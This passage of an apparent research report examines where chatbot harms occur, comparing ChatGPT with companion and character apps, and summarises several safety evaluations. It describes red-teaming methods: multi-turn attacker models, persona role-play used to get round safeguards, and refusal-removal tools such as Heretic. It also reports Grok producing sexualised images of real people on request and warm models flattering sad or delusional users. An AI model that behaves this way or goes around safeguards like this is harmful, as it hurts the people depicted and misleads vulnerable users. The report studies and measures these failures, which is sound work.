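Sexualisation, the most common harm in the study of children, usually involves a different sort of product, an image generator. Jiao and colleagues define it as sexual depictions of minors made or altered with AI. The child depicted may never have used the tool.

In 2023 pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to make fake nude images from ordinary photographs of female classmates, and the images spread through messaging groups. The app's users were harming other people, so testing how it treated its users would have missed the harm, and a harm rate per user would be misleading.

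The case against open-weight models is strongest for sexual images. Bengio and colleagues reported that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A small company can build a simple app around such a model and charge for each picture. However, Jiao and colleagues do not identify the model behind the Almendralejo app, and people have used closed models for similar purposes. The AIID describes a criminal network, Storm-2139, that used stolen credentials to access AI services, bypassed their safeguards and made intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft disrupted the operation and sued.

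Early in 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the assistant built into the site by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Most showed adults, but thousands appeared to show children. xAI, a large company, ran both the image model and the site where the pictures openly appeared, so the episode involved neither an open-weight model nor an obscure app.

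An incident database could give Grok's 3 million images one entry and the Almendralejo pictures another, so counting entries would make the two look equal. Counting news articles would be no better, because newspapers cover X far more closely than they cover a nudification app.

The two kinds of tool also need different responses. xAI could restrict Grok's image editing for all users at once, and began to do so in January. No company can restrict an image model that people have already downloaded. An evaluator who finds a fault in Grok's image editing can report it to xAI, but one who finds the same fault in an open model may have to approach the app stores, payment companies or websites that help people sell access to the model.

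### How cases get into the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone has to detect it, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. Small differences in the chance of passing each stage multiply across all six.

As an invented example, suppose a harm involving a famous assistant has an 80% chance of passing each of the six stages, and a harm involving an obscure app has a 50% chance. The first would have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of passing all six, and the second a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶). If a database contained 90 cases involving assistants and 10 involving obscure apps, the true numbers would be about 340 and 640, so obscure apps would account for most of the harms. If the obscure apps' chance at each stage were 70% instead, their 10 cases would represent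 only about 85 harms, a fifth of the total. The result depends heavily on the real chances, which nobody has measured.

News coverage varies widely even between incidents involving the same platform. The AIID has 38 reports for Setzer's death and 3 for Peralta's, although both were young teenagers who had used Character.AI. Peralta died first, but the entry for her death came later and relies on her parents' lawsuit. Without the suit, her death might not be in the database.

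Interest in AI as a whole also affects the totals. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) notes that the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report, counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. But the OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* found that the number of incidents in its monitor was rising while their share of all AI news events was stable, so the rise may only reflect newspapers running more stories about AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* describes how newspapers' interest also shifts between subjects, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

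Lawsuits also tend to name companies with money, because American injury lawyers often work for a share of what they recover and need a defendant that can pay. Suits against Character.AI have also named Google, which had licensed the platform's technology. The Lebanese family sued in California, where OpenAI is based. A tiny company with few assets and no American office is a much less attractive target, no matter how much harm its app does. Because lawsuits generate news and the databases draw on news reports, cases that no lawyer will take are also less likely to be recorded as incidents.

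Families also need to know what happened. A parent who opens a child's ChatGPT account may find months of dated conversations, and a court can order OpenAI to hand over its logs. When someone runs an uncensored model on a home computer, no company holds a copy of the conversations, and a relative who finds the program may not recognise it as a chatbot.

Even when an app makes the news, its base model may remain unknown. Many companion apps do not disclose their models, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer a developer from corporate relationships, so the entry names only the app. This is careful editing, but the databases will therefore understate the role of open-weight models even in the cases they contain.

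Some biases make harms from small apps more likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to pick up sudden, dramatic and novel harms, and a death after a romance with a chatbot is all three. The Belgian case became international news although few people had heard of Chai. So a suicide linked to a small app has some chance of attracting attention, while a user's slow withdrawal from friends has very little. The shortage of recorded deaths is therefore some evidence that small apps don't cause a great many, but the shortage of recorded dependence is hardly evidence that dependence is rare.

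### How well the cases fit the claim about open-weight persona apps

The records only partly support the claim that much of the harm comes from fine-tuned open-weight persona apps. They provide reasonable evidence that personas are involved in serious harm. Character.AI and Chai both sold conversation with characters, and both have been at the centre of cases about suicide. The evidence that the models were open-weight is much weaker. Chai used an open-weight model, but Character.AI was using its own models when Peralta and Setzer died, and many other persona products used closed models through an API.

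Cases involving image generators provide better evidence against open-weight models, but image generators are not persona apps, and they harm people mainly through what users make with them. Counting these cases with those involving companion apps would make the claim look stronger than it is.

The ChatGPT cases are evidence that large companies' assistants play more than a small part in the harm. They do not show that assistants cause most of it, because ChatGPT has far more users than any companion app, and its maker is rich, famous and easy to trace. Even one proven case would justify testing assistants for harm that develops over long conversations, but the ChatGPT cases cannot show that the small apps are safe.

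## Which systems people use, and how much

OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Character.AI has claimed 20 million monthly users, according to Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship*. If both products harmed their users at the same rate, ChatGPT would harm about sixty times as many people. Character.AI's bankruptcy may now send its users elsewhere.

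Figures for other systems come from app store listings of companion apps, a routing service's logs of requests that developers send to models, websites that host uncensored models, company announcements of user totals, and polls of teenagers. These figures are in different units, such as apps, downloads, accounts and people, so researchers can't just add them up.

### Companion apps in the stores

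Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) compiled the fullest list of companion apps for *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*. In October 2025 they searched Apple's App Store and Google Play for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend", taking at most 249 results per search. Removing duplicates within each store left 881 listings.

To stay on the list, an app had to offer characters with a lasting identity, allow free conversation, and generate its replies with an AI model instead of a script. The researchers judged this from the store pages. They rejected 255 listings that did not qualify and 36 more whose characters mainly did tasks, such as designing tattoos. Another 31 disappeared from the stores before anyone could classify them. That left 559 listings for 489 different apps, since 70 apps appeared in both stores.

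Rauh and colleagues' narrower search had found just over 130. A commercial count reported by Public Citizen falls in between. Appfigures, which tracks the app market, found 337 active, revenue-earning companion products worldwide, more than a third of them released in 2025. It also recorded 118 million downloads in 2024, but that total includes every app a person downloads, even those they delete the same day.

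Even the count of 489 is incomplete. An app that calls itself a story game or a therapist may not turn up in any of the three searches, and Brigham and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms do not cover every way of describing a relationship. They excluded general assistants but included Grok because its iPhone app offers companion characters.

The app-store surveys also left out services that people reach through a web browser, such as JanitorAI. This is a serious gap because Apple and Google review apps before listing them and can remove them later, while websites don't need their approval. If weaker safeguards are more common on the web, a survey of app stores will make companion products look safer than they are. Such surveys also miss models that people run on their own computers.

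### From thirty apps to 489

In December 2025 one of the researchers worked through 30 of the apps on Android phones and iPhones, from signing up to trying to delete the account. The team had chosen the ten apps with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the top 10%, and ten at random from the remaining 90%. They ranked apps by number of reviews because Apple does not publish the number of installations. Reviews build up over an app's lifetime, so a new app that is growing fast may still rank low.

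The researchers found that 14 of the 30 apps (47%) displayed a disclaimer that the character's words came from an AI: seven in the top tier, four in the middle tier and three in the bottom tier. This percentage is not a good estimate for all 489 apps, because the ten apps in the top tier represent only themselves while the ten in the bottom tier represent about 440. Weighting each app by the number of apps in its tier divided by the number sampled corrects for this, as weighting does for the hospitals in NEISS.

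| Tier | Apps in tier | Apps sampled | Weight | Sampled apps with a disclaimer | Estimated apps with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most reviewed | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Rest of the top tenth | 39 | 10 | 3.9 | 4 | 16 |
| Remaining 90% | 440 | 10 | 44 | 3 | 132 |
| All apps | 489 | 30 | | 14 | 155 |

The estimate is 155 of 489, or about 32%. The tier sizes are approximate because the researchers ranked apps within each store and used the higher rank for apps sold in both.

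Brigham and colleagues do not make this calculation, and they say they do not present their counts as "fully representative". Ten apps per tier leave a wide margin of error. One more app with a disclaimer in the bottom tier would have raised the estimate to 41%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 23%. The bottom tier's result, three apps out of ten, has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. Even if the figures for the other two tiers were exactly right, the share for all 489 apps could be anywhere from 11% to 63%.

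Counting each app once is also the wrong way to estimate harm to users, because it gives an app with fifty users the same weight as one with a million. Nobody has published how use divides among the tiers, so the last column of the next table uses assumed shares of 80% for the top ten apps, 15% for the next 39 and 5% for the remaining 440.

| Feature | Sampled apps with it, by tier | Share of sample | Estimated share of apps | Share of use, if use splits 80/15/5 |
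|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclaimer | 7, 4, 3 | 47% | 32% | 64% |
| Parental controls in the app | 4, 0, 0 | 13% | 1% | 32% |
| Adult rating but no age check in the app | 0, 3, 2 | 17% | 20% | 6% |
| Photorealistic characters | 7, 8, 7 | 73% | 71% | 72% |

Photorealistic characters are about equally common in every tier, so the choice of weights hardly matters. For parental controls it matters enormously. Almost no apps may have them, yet a third of use may take place in apps that do. A regulator checking whether companies obey a rule would want the share of apps, and someone estimating how many teenagers have some protection would want the share of use. (Even the 1% is uncertain, because finding parental controls in none of ten apps is compatible with a true share of up to 30% in the bottom tier.)

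The sample also includes many character platforms besides Character.AI. Sixteen of the 30 apps let users publish characters for others to talk to, spread almost evenly across the tiers (six, five and five). With the same weights, an estimated half of the 489 apps are character platforms, again with a wide margin of error.

These figures describe what the apps offer but don't show whether it works. Of the 14 apps with disclaimers, nine put them at the top of the chat, where they scrolled out of sight as messages accumulated, and only two kept one visible throughout.

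### Traffic through one router

App stores do not list which model each app uses. The largest public record of this is the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic (a token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one).

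By late 2025 open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter, and about 52% of open-weight use was role-play. Programming came second with 15% to 20%. Multiplying the first two figures suggests that role-play on open-weight models made up about 17% of all OpenRouter tokens.

Role-play had also been moving away from closed models. Their share of it fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by the autumn, when Western open-weight models had 43% and Chinese ones about 15%. Aubakirova and colleagues think open-weight models attract role-players because they are cheap, easy to customise and less restricted by content filters.

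This is the best evidence so far that open-weight models are important to products built around a persona. It does not show that the models were fine-tuned, because a prompt alone can create a persona. Closed models also account for 42% of role-play, so a good deal of persona use relies on companies whose models evaluators already test.

"Role-play" also covers more than companionship, so the category combines users playing fantasy games with users confiding in an AI partner. Nearly 60% of these tokens concerned role-playing games, about 16% came under resources for writers, and about 15% were adult content.

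An automatic classifier from Google labelled about 0.25% of prompts, using no more than the first 1,000 characters of each, and the researchers did not read any conversations. In a role-play app, those characters may well be the developer's description of the persona rather than the user's words. OpenRouter took the sample from users who had agreed to share data for a discount, and people with something embarrassing to hide may have been less willing to agree. Most of the analyses leave out prompts that fitted no category, so the true share of role-play in open-weight use may be below 52%.

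Counting tokens also gives extra weight to long conversations. A chatbot product normally sends the model the conversation so far with each new message, and the study counts that text every time. If a conversation has 50 exchanges of 200 tokens each, the first request uses 200 tokens, the second 400, and the fiftieth 10,000, for a total of 255,000. Fifty separate questions of the same length would use 10,000. Many products cut off old messages, which reduces the difference, but a role-player will still use far more tokens than someone who asks the same number of unrelated questions.

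OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and enthusiasts, so Aubakirova and colleagues overstate when they call it "a representative lens" on how people use language models. Programming made up more than half of its tokens by late 2025. On ChatGPT, coding help accounts for only 4.6% of requests, according to OpenAI data that Rijo (2026) reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. One figure counts tokens and the other counts requests, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The largest category on ChatGPT is practical advice, at 28.1%.

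OpenRouter is also small. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute, which would add up to 100 trillion in less than 12 days. That figure excludes conversations in ChatGPT itself. OpenRouter's records would not include a companion app that runs its own copy of Llama on rented servers, or Meta's characters on Instagram.

### Uncensored models and models run at home

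Researchers can count copies of downloadable models, but not the conversations people have with them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* covers 3,471 original uncensored models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Compression makes a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It also makes the model very hard to withdraw, because other accounts keep offering copies after the original is gone.

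The number of uncensored models is a poor guide to how much people use them. Heretic, a tool that removes a model's refusals with a single command, began to spread in November 2025. People published about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month afterwards. But growth in software built on uncensored models had already started to accelerate in mid-2025. The paper links this to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to install and run a model. People seem to use the models that are convenient, and most of the others on Hugging Face may have few users.

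Of the 1,643 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models, 37% were general chatbots, and only 92 (about 6%) were for sexual role-play or storytelling. These 92 were also obscure, averaging 3.7 GitHub stars. The most popular had 81.

GitHub provides little evidence that uncensored companions have a large following. But it is a poor place to look for one, because a company that sells an AI girlfriend has no reason to publish its code. Stars come from people with GitHub accounts, who may be a small share of an application's users. The developers of 110 of the projects mentioned Telegram, a messaging service where anyone can chat with a bot without installing a model, so a project with three stars could run a bot with thousands of users.

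The classification is uncertain because a language model sorted the search results in a single pass and no person checked a sample. The searches also missed private projects and models that people run for themselves.

Developers use some of the models much more than others. One family of uncensored models, Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications. An evaluator who tested a few versions of Dolphin would therefore cover more of this software than one who tested hundreds of models at random. Dolphin's creator also made a version for Venice.ai, which sells access to uncensored models, including one for role-play.

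### General assistants

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI announced 1.2 billion in September 2026. These figures may count some people more than once. According to Radar Digital, in a 2025 study of ChatGPT use, OpenAI counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. Someone with two accounts was therefore counted twice, and someone who cleared their cookies may have been too. OpenAI may have changed its method since then.

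Counting some users twice makes the harm rate per person look too low. If the 1.2 billion users were really 1 billion people, the rate would be 20% higher than it appeared. An error of that size would matter in a comparison of ChatGPT with Gemini, but hardly at all in a comparison with a product that has a sixtieth as many users.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on the next largest AI app, and also four times as long as on all other AI apps combined. Both figures can be exact only if nobody uses a third app, so they must be rough, and they come from a company advertising its growth. If they are close, ChatGPT accounts for about 80% of the time people spend in AI apps. The 90% share of all hours for general assistants in the invented table at the start of the report therefore looks reasonable, at least for apps.

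OpenAI's published data about its users also has gaps. Its quarterly analysis covers only consumer plans, not business or education products, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Gizmodo reported that the 2025 study of what people use ChatGPT for excluded everyone under 18.

Dividing products into assistants and companions also undercounts companionship, because some people use general assistants as companions. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers. A count of hours by product would put all these users' time with GPT-4o under "assistant".

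### What surveys of teenagers add

Surveys can include the under-18s whom companies leave out. In September and October 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 how they used chatbots, and weighted the answers to represent teenagers who live with their parents, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Of these teenagers, 46% used a chatbot at least once a week and 36% never used one, according to eMarketer's *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week*. ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 59%, compared with 23% for Gemini and 20% for Meta AI.

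Most of this use was ordinary. Pew Research Center (McClain, Anderson and colleagues) found that 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). The 12% is equivalent to 19% of the teenagers who use chatbots. Given the sample size, the sampling error on the 12% is about two percentage points either way.

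Other surveys give much higher figures for companionship. Public Citizen cites a Common Sense Media survey, also from 2025, in which nearly three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion and over half did so at least a few times a month. But Pew found that only 64% used any chatbot, so the two surveys cannot have been measuring the same thing. Having used a companion once is different from using chatbots now, and a teenager might also count a friendly chat with ChatGPT as using a companion. Neither survey is necessarily wrong, but comparing companion use from one with ChatGPT use from the other would be meaningless.

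The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, found that 42% of students said that they or a friend used AI for mental health support, as a friend or to escape from real life. If only 5% of students did so, scattered at random, and every student answered for themselves and ten friends, about 43% would say yes (1 − 0.95¹¹). Real friends resemble each other and don't tell each other everything, so the true figure is probably above 5%, but it could be far below 42%.

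Surveys of this size include too few users of any one small app to measure its use reliably. If one teenager in a thousand used an app, Pew would expect to find only one or two users among its 1,458 respondents. Yet 200 such apps could together reach a fifth of all teenagers, if no teenager used more than one. Pollsters could ask about small companion apps as a group, then ask respondents to name the one they use.

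### A low rate on a very large product

The best public estimate of how many people at risk use a chatbot comes from OpenAI, which makes the largest one. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

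The Decoder calculated that, of 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. Some people belong to more than one group, so the figures can't be added. If the 0.15% rate still held for 1.2 billion users, it would now be 1.8 million people a week.

OpenAI warns that when something is this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a great deal. Suppose that 0.10% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, and that an automatic detector caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.08% of users correctly and 0.07% incorrectly. An analyst who counted the flags would report 0.15%, and nearly half of those users would be false alarms. The count could also be too low, because a detector can miss people who hint at their plans.

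These people were at risk, but ChatGPT didn't necessarily harm them. Many were probably suicidal before they opened the app, and some may have got useful help. Estimating harm also requires knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly and what happened next. OpenAI reported that its new model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people get a bad response each week. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it says that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

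The estimate is still useful for comparing products of different sizes. To match the number of ChatGPT users who showed signs of suicidal planning in October 2025, 6% of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users would have had to show them, which is forty times ChatGPT's rate. An app with 1 million users could not have matched ChatGPT's number even if all of them had shown these signs.

The same applies to the 440 small apps in the bottom tier. If each had 10,000 weekly users, they would have 4.4 million in total, and 27% of those users would have to be at risk to match ChatGPT's 1.2 million. Nobody knows the real average, and a few unexpectedly popular apps could raise it a lot. But to reach as many suicidal people as ChatGPT does, small companion apps would need either a much larger audience than anyone has found or an extraordinarily high share of users in crisis.

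Struggling users are probably somewhat concentrated on companion apps. According to a Harvard case study cited by Public Citizen, Replika's own research found that its heavy users were often dealing with problems such as trauma, terminal illness or divorce. In a survey by the British non-profit Internet Matters, 12% of children who used companions did so because they had nobody else to talk to, rising to 23% among vulnerable children. A rate several times ChatGPT's would not be surprising, but forty times seems too high.

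The gap between ChatGPT and Character.AI is smaller in hours of use than in number of users. Public Citizen reports that Character.AI's users have averaged as much as 93 minutes a day. If 5 million people used it for that long in a day, and 600 million people used ChatGPT for ten minutes each, ChatGPT would have 120 times as many users but only about 13 times as many hours. If the harm comes from long hours of attachment, Character.AI would then need 13 times ChatGPT's harm rate per hour to do as much damage. That is a much higher rate, but product testers have found enough problems with character platforms that it shouldn't be ruled out.

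People also become emotionally attached to general-purpose chatbots, as they do to companion apps. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment in October 2025. That may be more users than most companion apps have. An evaluator looking for people who depend on an AI companion would find a very large group of them on ChatGPT.

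## Whether a safety result for a model holds for the apps built on it

Nobody can test 489 companion apps every time one of them changes. If a safety result for a base model also held for the apps built on it, evaluators could learn about hundreds of apps by testing a few popular base models. Otherwise, they would have to test the apps themselves.

A safety result could hold strictly, with an app giving unsafe replies as often as its base model does. It could also hold more loosely, with safer models making safer apps even if every app is less safe than its base model. An evaluator could then rank apps by testing their base models, without knowing how often any app fails.

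### What changes between the model and the app

During training, a model learns to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can make it less likely to refuse them, even when the new examples are harmless. If a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of conversations in which a character stays in role and goes along with the user, the model may also learn to go along with dangerous requests.

A persona gives the model a character to play, and staying in character can conflict with giving cautious advice. A model playing a gangster, for example, would break character if it recommended a lawyer. People who want to get around a model's safeguards often ask it to play a role for this reason, and a companion app has its model play one all the time.

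In a long conversation, the model builds on its own earlier replies, so a character that has agreed with a user thirty times is more likely to agree again. The user also has more chances to get an unsafe reply.

An app can also have more or fewer filters than the evaluator tested. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 20% of an evaluator's prompts, and an app's filter stops nine in ten of those replies. The app then gives unsafe replies to 2% of the prompts. Suppose another app has no filter, and its developer adds a persona that raises the rate to 60%. The evaluator could not have predicted either app's rate from the model's 20% alone.

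### Sixteen character platforms

In the largest published comparison, apps did far worse than models. Wei, Zhang and Tyson put 5,000 harmful questions to 16 character platforms and ten general-purpose models, and presented the results in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* at a security conference in February 2026.

The researchers chose the platforms from the most visited in an online index of AI services. The largest was Character.AI, with more than 100 million visits a month, and the smallest was Botify AI, with about half a million. They left out Replika because it gives each user a single private companion.

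On each platform, the researchers picked 100 popular characters and another 100 at random from the default listing. They shuffled the questions and split them among the popular characters, 50 to each, then reshuffled them and did the same with the random characters. They therefore put the whole set to each platform twice, which produced 160,000 answers in all. Each question was asked in a new chat. Because some characters open with a fixed line whatever the user writes, the researchers asked each question twice in a row and judged the two replies together.

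The researchers used the harder, "attack-enhanced" questions from SALAD-Bench, a public test set with 16 categories of harm, including fraud, toxic content and manipulation. An automated judge called MD-Judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe. Sexual content did not count against characters that were allowed to produce it.

On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions and the general models to 17.7%. Joyland was the least safe platform, at about 80%, and LoveScape was the safest, at just under 39%. Even LoveScape did worse than every general model, all of which stayed below 25%. The gap was especially wide for stereotypes and false beliefs, where the general models gave almost no unsafe answers and the median platform gave them around 60% of the time.

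Mistakes by the judge cannot explain this gap. When the researchers labelled 500 answers by hand, MD-Judge agreed with them on 85%. Judging from their published figures, it caught 88% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged about 19% of the safe ones. If those error rates held for both groups, the platforms' true average would be about 67% unsafe answers, and nearly all of the general models' 17.7% could be false alarms.

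Popular characters scored worse on safety than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. The largest differences were about 10 percentage points. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safeguards may make characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason not to add them. If people mostly talk to popular characters, a random sample of characters will make many platforms look safer than they are for the typical user.

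Characters on the same platform also differed from one another by more than chance would explain. Those with cruel, vain or corrupt personalities scored about 13 points above their platform's average, and humble, optimistic or diplomatic ones scored about 10 points below it. If a platform runs all its characters on one model, the persona is the most likely reason for these differences. This is the study's best evidence that personas matter, although people who write cruel characters may also give them other instructions that make them less safe.

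The study cannot show how much an app changes its base model, because Wei and colleagues did not test the platforms' own base models with and without the persona. The 47-point gap reflects both the choice of model and the effects of fine-tuning, personas and filters. A platform that chose a model with weak safeguards would have scored badly even without a persona.

The questions were also hostile and each was asked on its own, whereas most users probably don't open a chat with a fictional character by asking how to commit fraud. The general models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so the gap between these platforms and today's assistants may be different. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the unsafe text belongs in fiction, since a story with only inoffensive characters would be dull.

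### Fine-tuning for role-play and warmth

Testing models before and after fine-tuning avoids the problem of unknown base models. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) used AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, to measure the safety of 95 models, each fine-tuned to play a particular role. After fine-tuning, their average safety score fell from 98.46 to 74.78, while their average role-playing score rose from 19.62 to 27.32. If the safety score is the percentage of safe replies, unsafe replies rose about sixteenfold, from 1.5% to 25%.

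The risk varied with the character's traits, so an evaluator could not estimate an app's score by subtracting 24 points from the base model's. The loss is also at least partly avoidable, because the paper proposes a different way of fine-tuning that improved role-play while largely preserving safety. Two companies could therefore build the same character from the same model and end up with very different risks.

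Companion apps also need to sound kind, and training a model for kindness can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models of different sizes and designs to give warmer replies. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original versions. They promoted conspiracy theories, got facts wrong and gave poor medical advice. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad.

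These errors differ from the failures that AdvBench measures. A warm model might still refuse to help with a weapon but tell a sad user that their doctor is wrong. An evaluator who tested only refusals would miss that error, and sad users are probably more common on a companion app than in a benchmark.

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on others. Wei and colleagues cite research in which training on a narrow task made models misbehave broadly, and other work in which fine-tuning unintentionally weakened safeguards. They suggest that something similar may explain why characters did so badly on stereotypes and false beliefs. They can't confirm this from their data because they did not observe how any platform trained its model.

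Developers who remove refusals on purpose also get uneven results. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that one removal method greatly reduced refusals in Llama 3.3 but not in Qwen3.

### Personas and longer conversations

An app maker who only writes a persona leaves the base model's training intact. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten unmodified models in this situation. They built 1,300 settings, each with an invented user, a companion character to suit that user, and a scenario that might lead to a particular harm. The harms included self-harm and hate speech, as well as harms that arise within a relationship, such as control, manipulation and infidelity.

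A second model played the user. The researchers told it which harm they were testing for, and it pushed the conversation towards that harm. The model under test received only its character description and the conversation. The researchers ran separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, and an automated judge marked each one safe or unsafe.

| Model playing the companion | Unsafe at one turn | Unsafe at seven turns |
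|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Average | 9.8% | 28.1% |

The unsafe share nearly tripled on average, so a one-turn test underestimates how often a seven-turn conversation goes wrong. But the order of the models changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two columns, where 1 would mean an identical order. The main exception is MiniMax-M3, which was second safest at one turn and fifth safest at seven.

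The rise could have happened even if safeguards don't weaken as a conversation continues, because a longer conversation gives the simulated user more chances to make it go wrong. If each turn had carried the same independent risk as a one-turn conversation, about 44% of the seven-turn conversations would have gone wrong, but only 28% did. The cause of the rise hardly matters to an app's users, because they have long conversations either way.

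Every conversation in this comparison included a companion character, so it measures the effect of conversation length, not of the persona. Qwen3-32B's rankings in two studies hint at the persona's effect. It was among the three safest of the ten general models that Wei and colleagues tested with plain questions, but the least safe of Liao and colleagues' ten at seven turns. Most of the other models in the second test were newer, which may explain part of its lower ranking. Even so, a good record of refusing blunt requests seems to be a poor guide to how a model behaves as a companion.

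Seven turns is also short for a companion app. *Persistent Personas?*, by Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, reports that seven models gradually stopped keeping to their assigned personas in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a persona's effect on safety stays the same throughout a conversation.

### The same assistant through two routes

General assistants allow a more direct comparison, because the same company often sells a model both through an API and in its own app. Steel and colleagues at McGill tested both in an audit of chatbots sold in Canada, published in June 2026. They took six kinds of harm from a Canadian online safety bill, including incitement to violence and encouraging children to harm themselves. An attacking model started each conversation on a harmless topic and steered it towards a harmful goal over up to 20 turns. A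 judge model from a company not included in the audit scored the replies.

Of 420 conversations, 145 (35%) ended with the assistant fully producing the harmful content. The rates for each assistant are based on about 60 conversations per route.

| Assistant | Through the API | In the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 5% |

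The differences between app and API for Gemini and Claude were small enough to be chance, so for those two the API result was a good guide to the product. ChatGPT's app did clearly better than its API, but Steel and colleagues could not tell whether the app's filters or the different model made the difference, because the app mostly served a smaller model than the API did.

Meta AI's filter blocked 87% of the conversations, usually at the harmless opening message. This kept harmful replies rare but would also frustrate ordinary users. The team had no API result for comparison, but a test of the model alone would have been little use for judging the app, because the filter stopped most conversations before the model could answer.

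A model update can greatly change the results for particular harms while barely changing the overall rate. When Google released a new Gemini Flash model during the audit, the team repeated the API tests, and the overall rate of successful attacks rose only from 58% to 62%. But successful attacks involving self-harm fell from 10 in 12 to 4 in 12, while those involving the bullying of children rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6. The samples are small, but an app maker who relied on the older model's score for either harm could have been badly misled after the update.

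Single tests were also unreliable. In 27% of the combinations of assistant, route, language and goal, the attack succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Some of that variation came from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time.

Adding a persona can make a model less safe than it is through the bare API, so Steel and colleagues are too optimistic about apps that do this when they describe the API's level of safety as a floor for the apps built on it. The audit covered four large companies' own assistants. Those companies have every reason to keep a product at least as safe as its model, but a small developer selling an uninhibited AI girlfriend may want its product to be less safe than the model.

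Other comparisons have found that models can behave worse either through the API or in the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns, with another model playing a user drawn to conspiracy theories or delusions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other bad behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 was slightly worse in the app. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in both settings, but the improvement was smaller in the app than through the API. When the researchers tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

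Wang, Baumann and colleagues (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026) sent identical prompts, within seconds of each other, to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the apps. Their nine tests covered ability, social bias and flattery, but included no harmful requests. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the apps. The largest gap was 28 points on a flattery test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with users much more often in the app than through the API.

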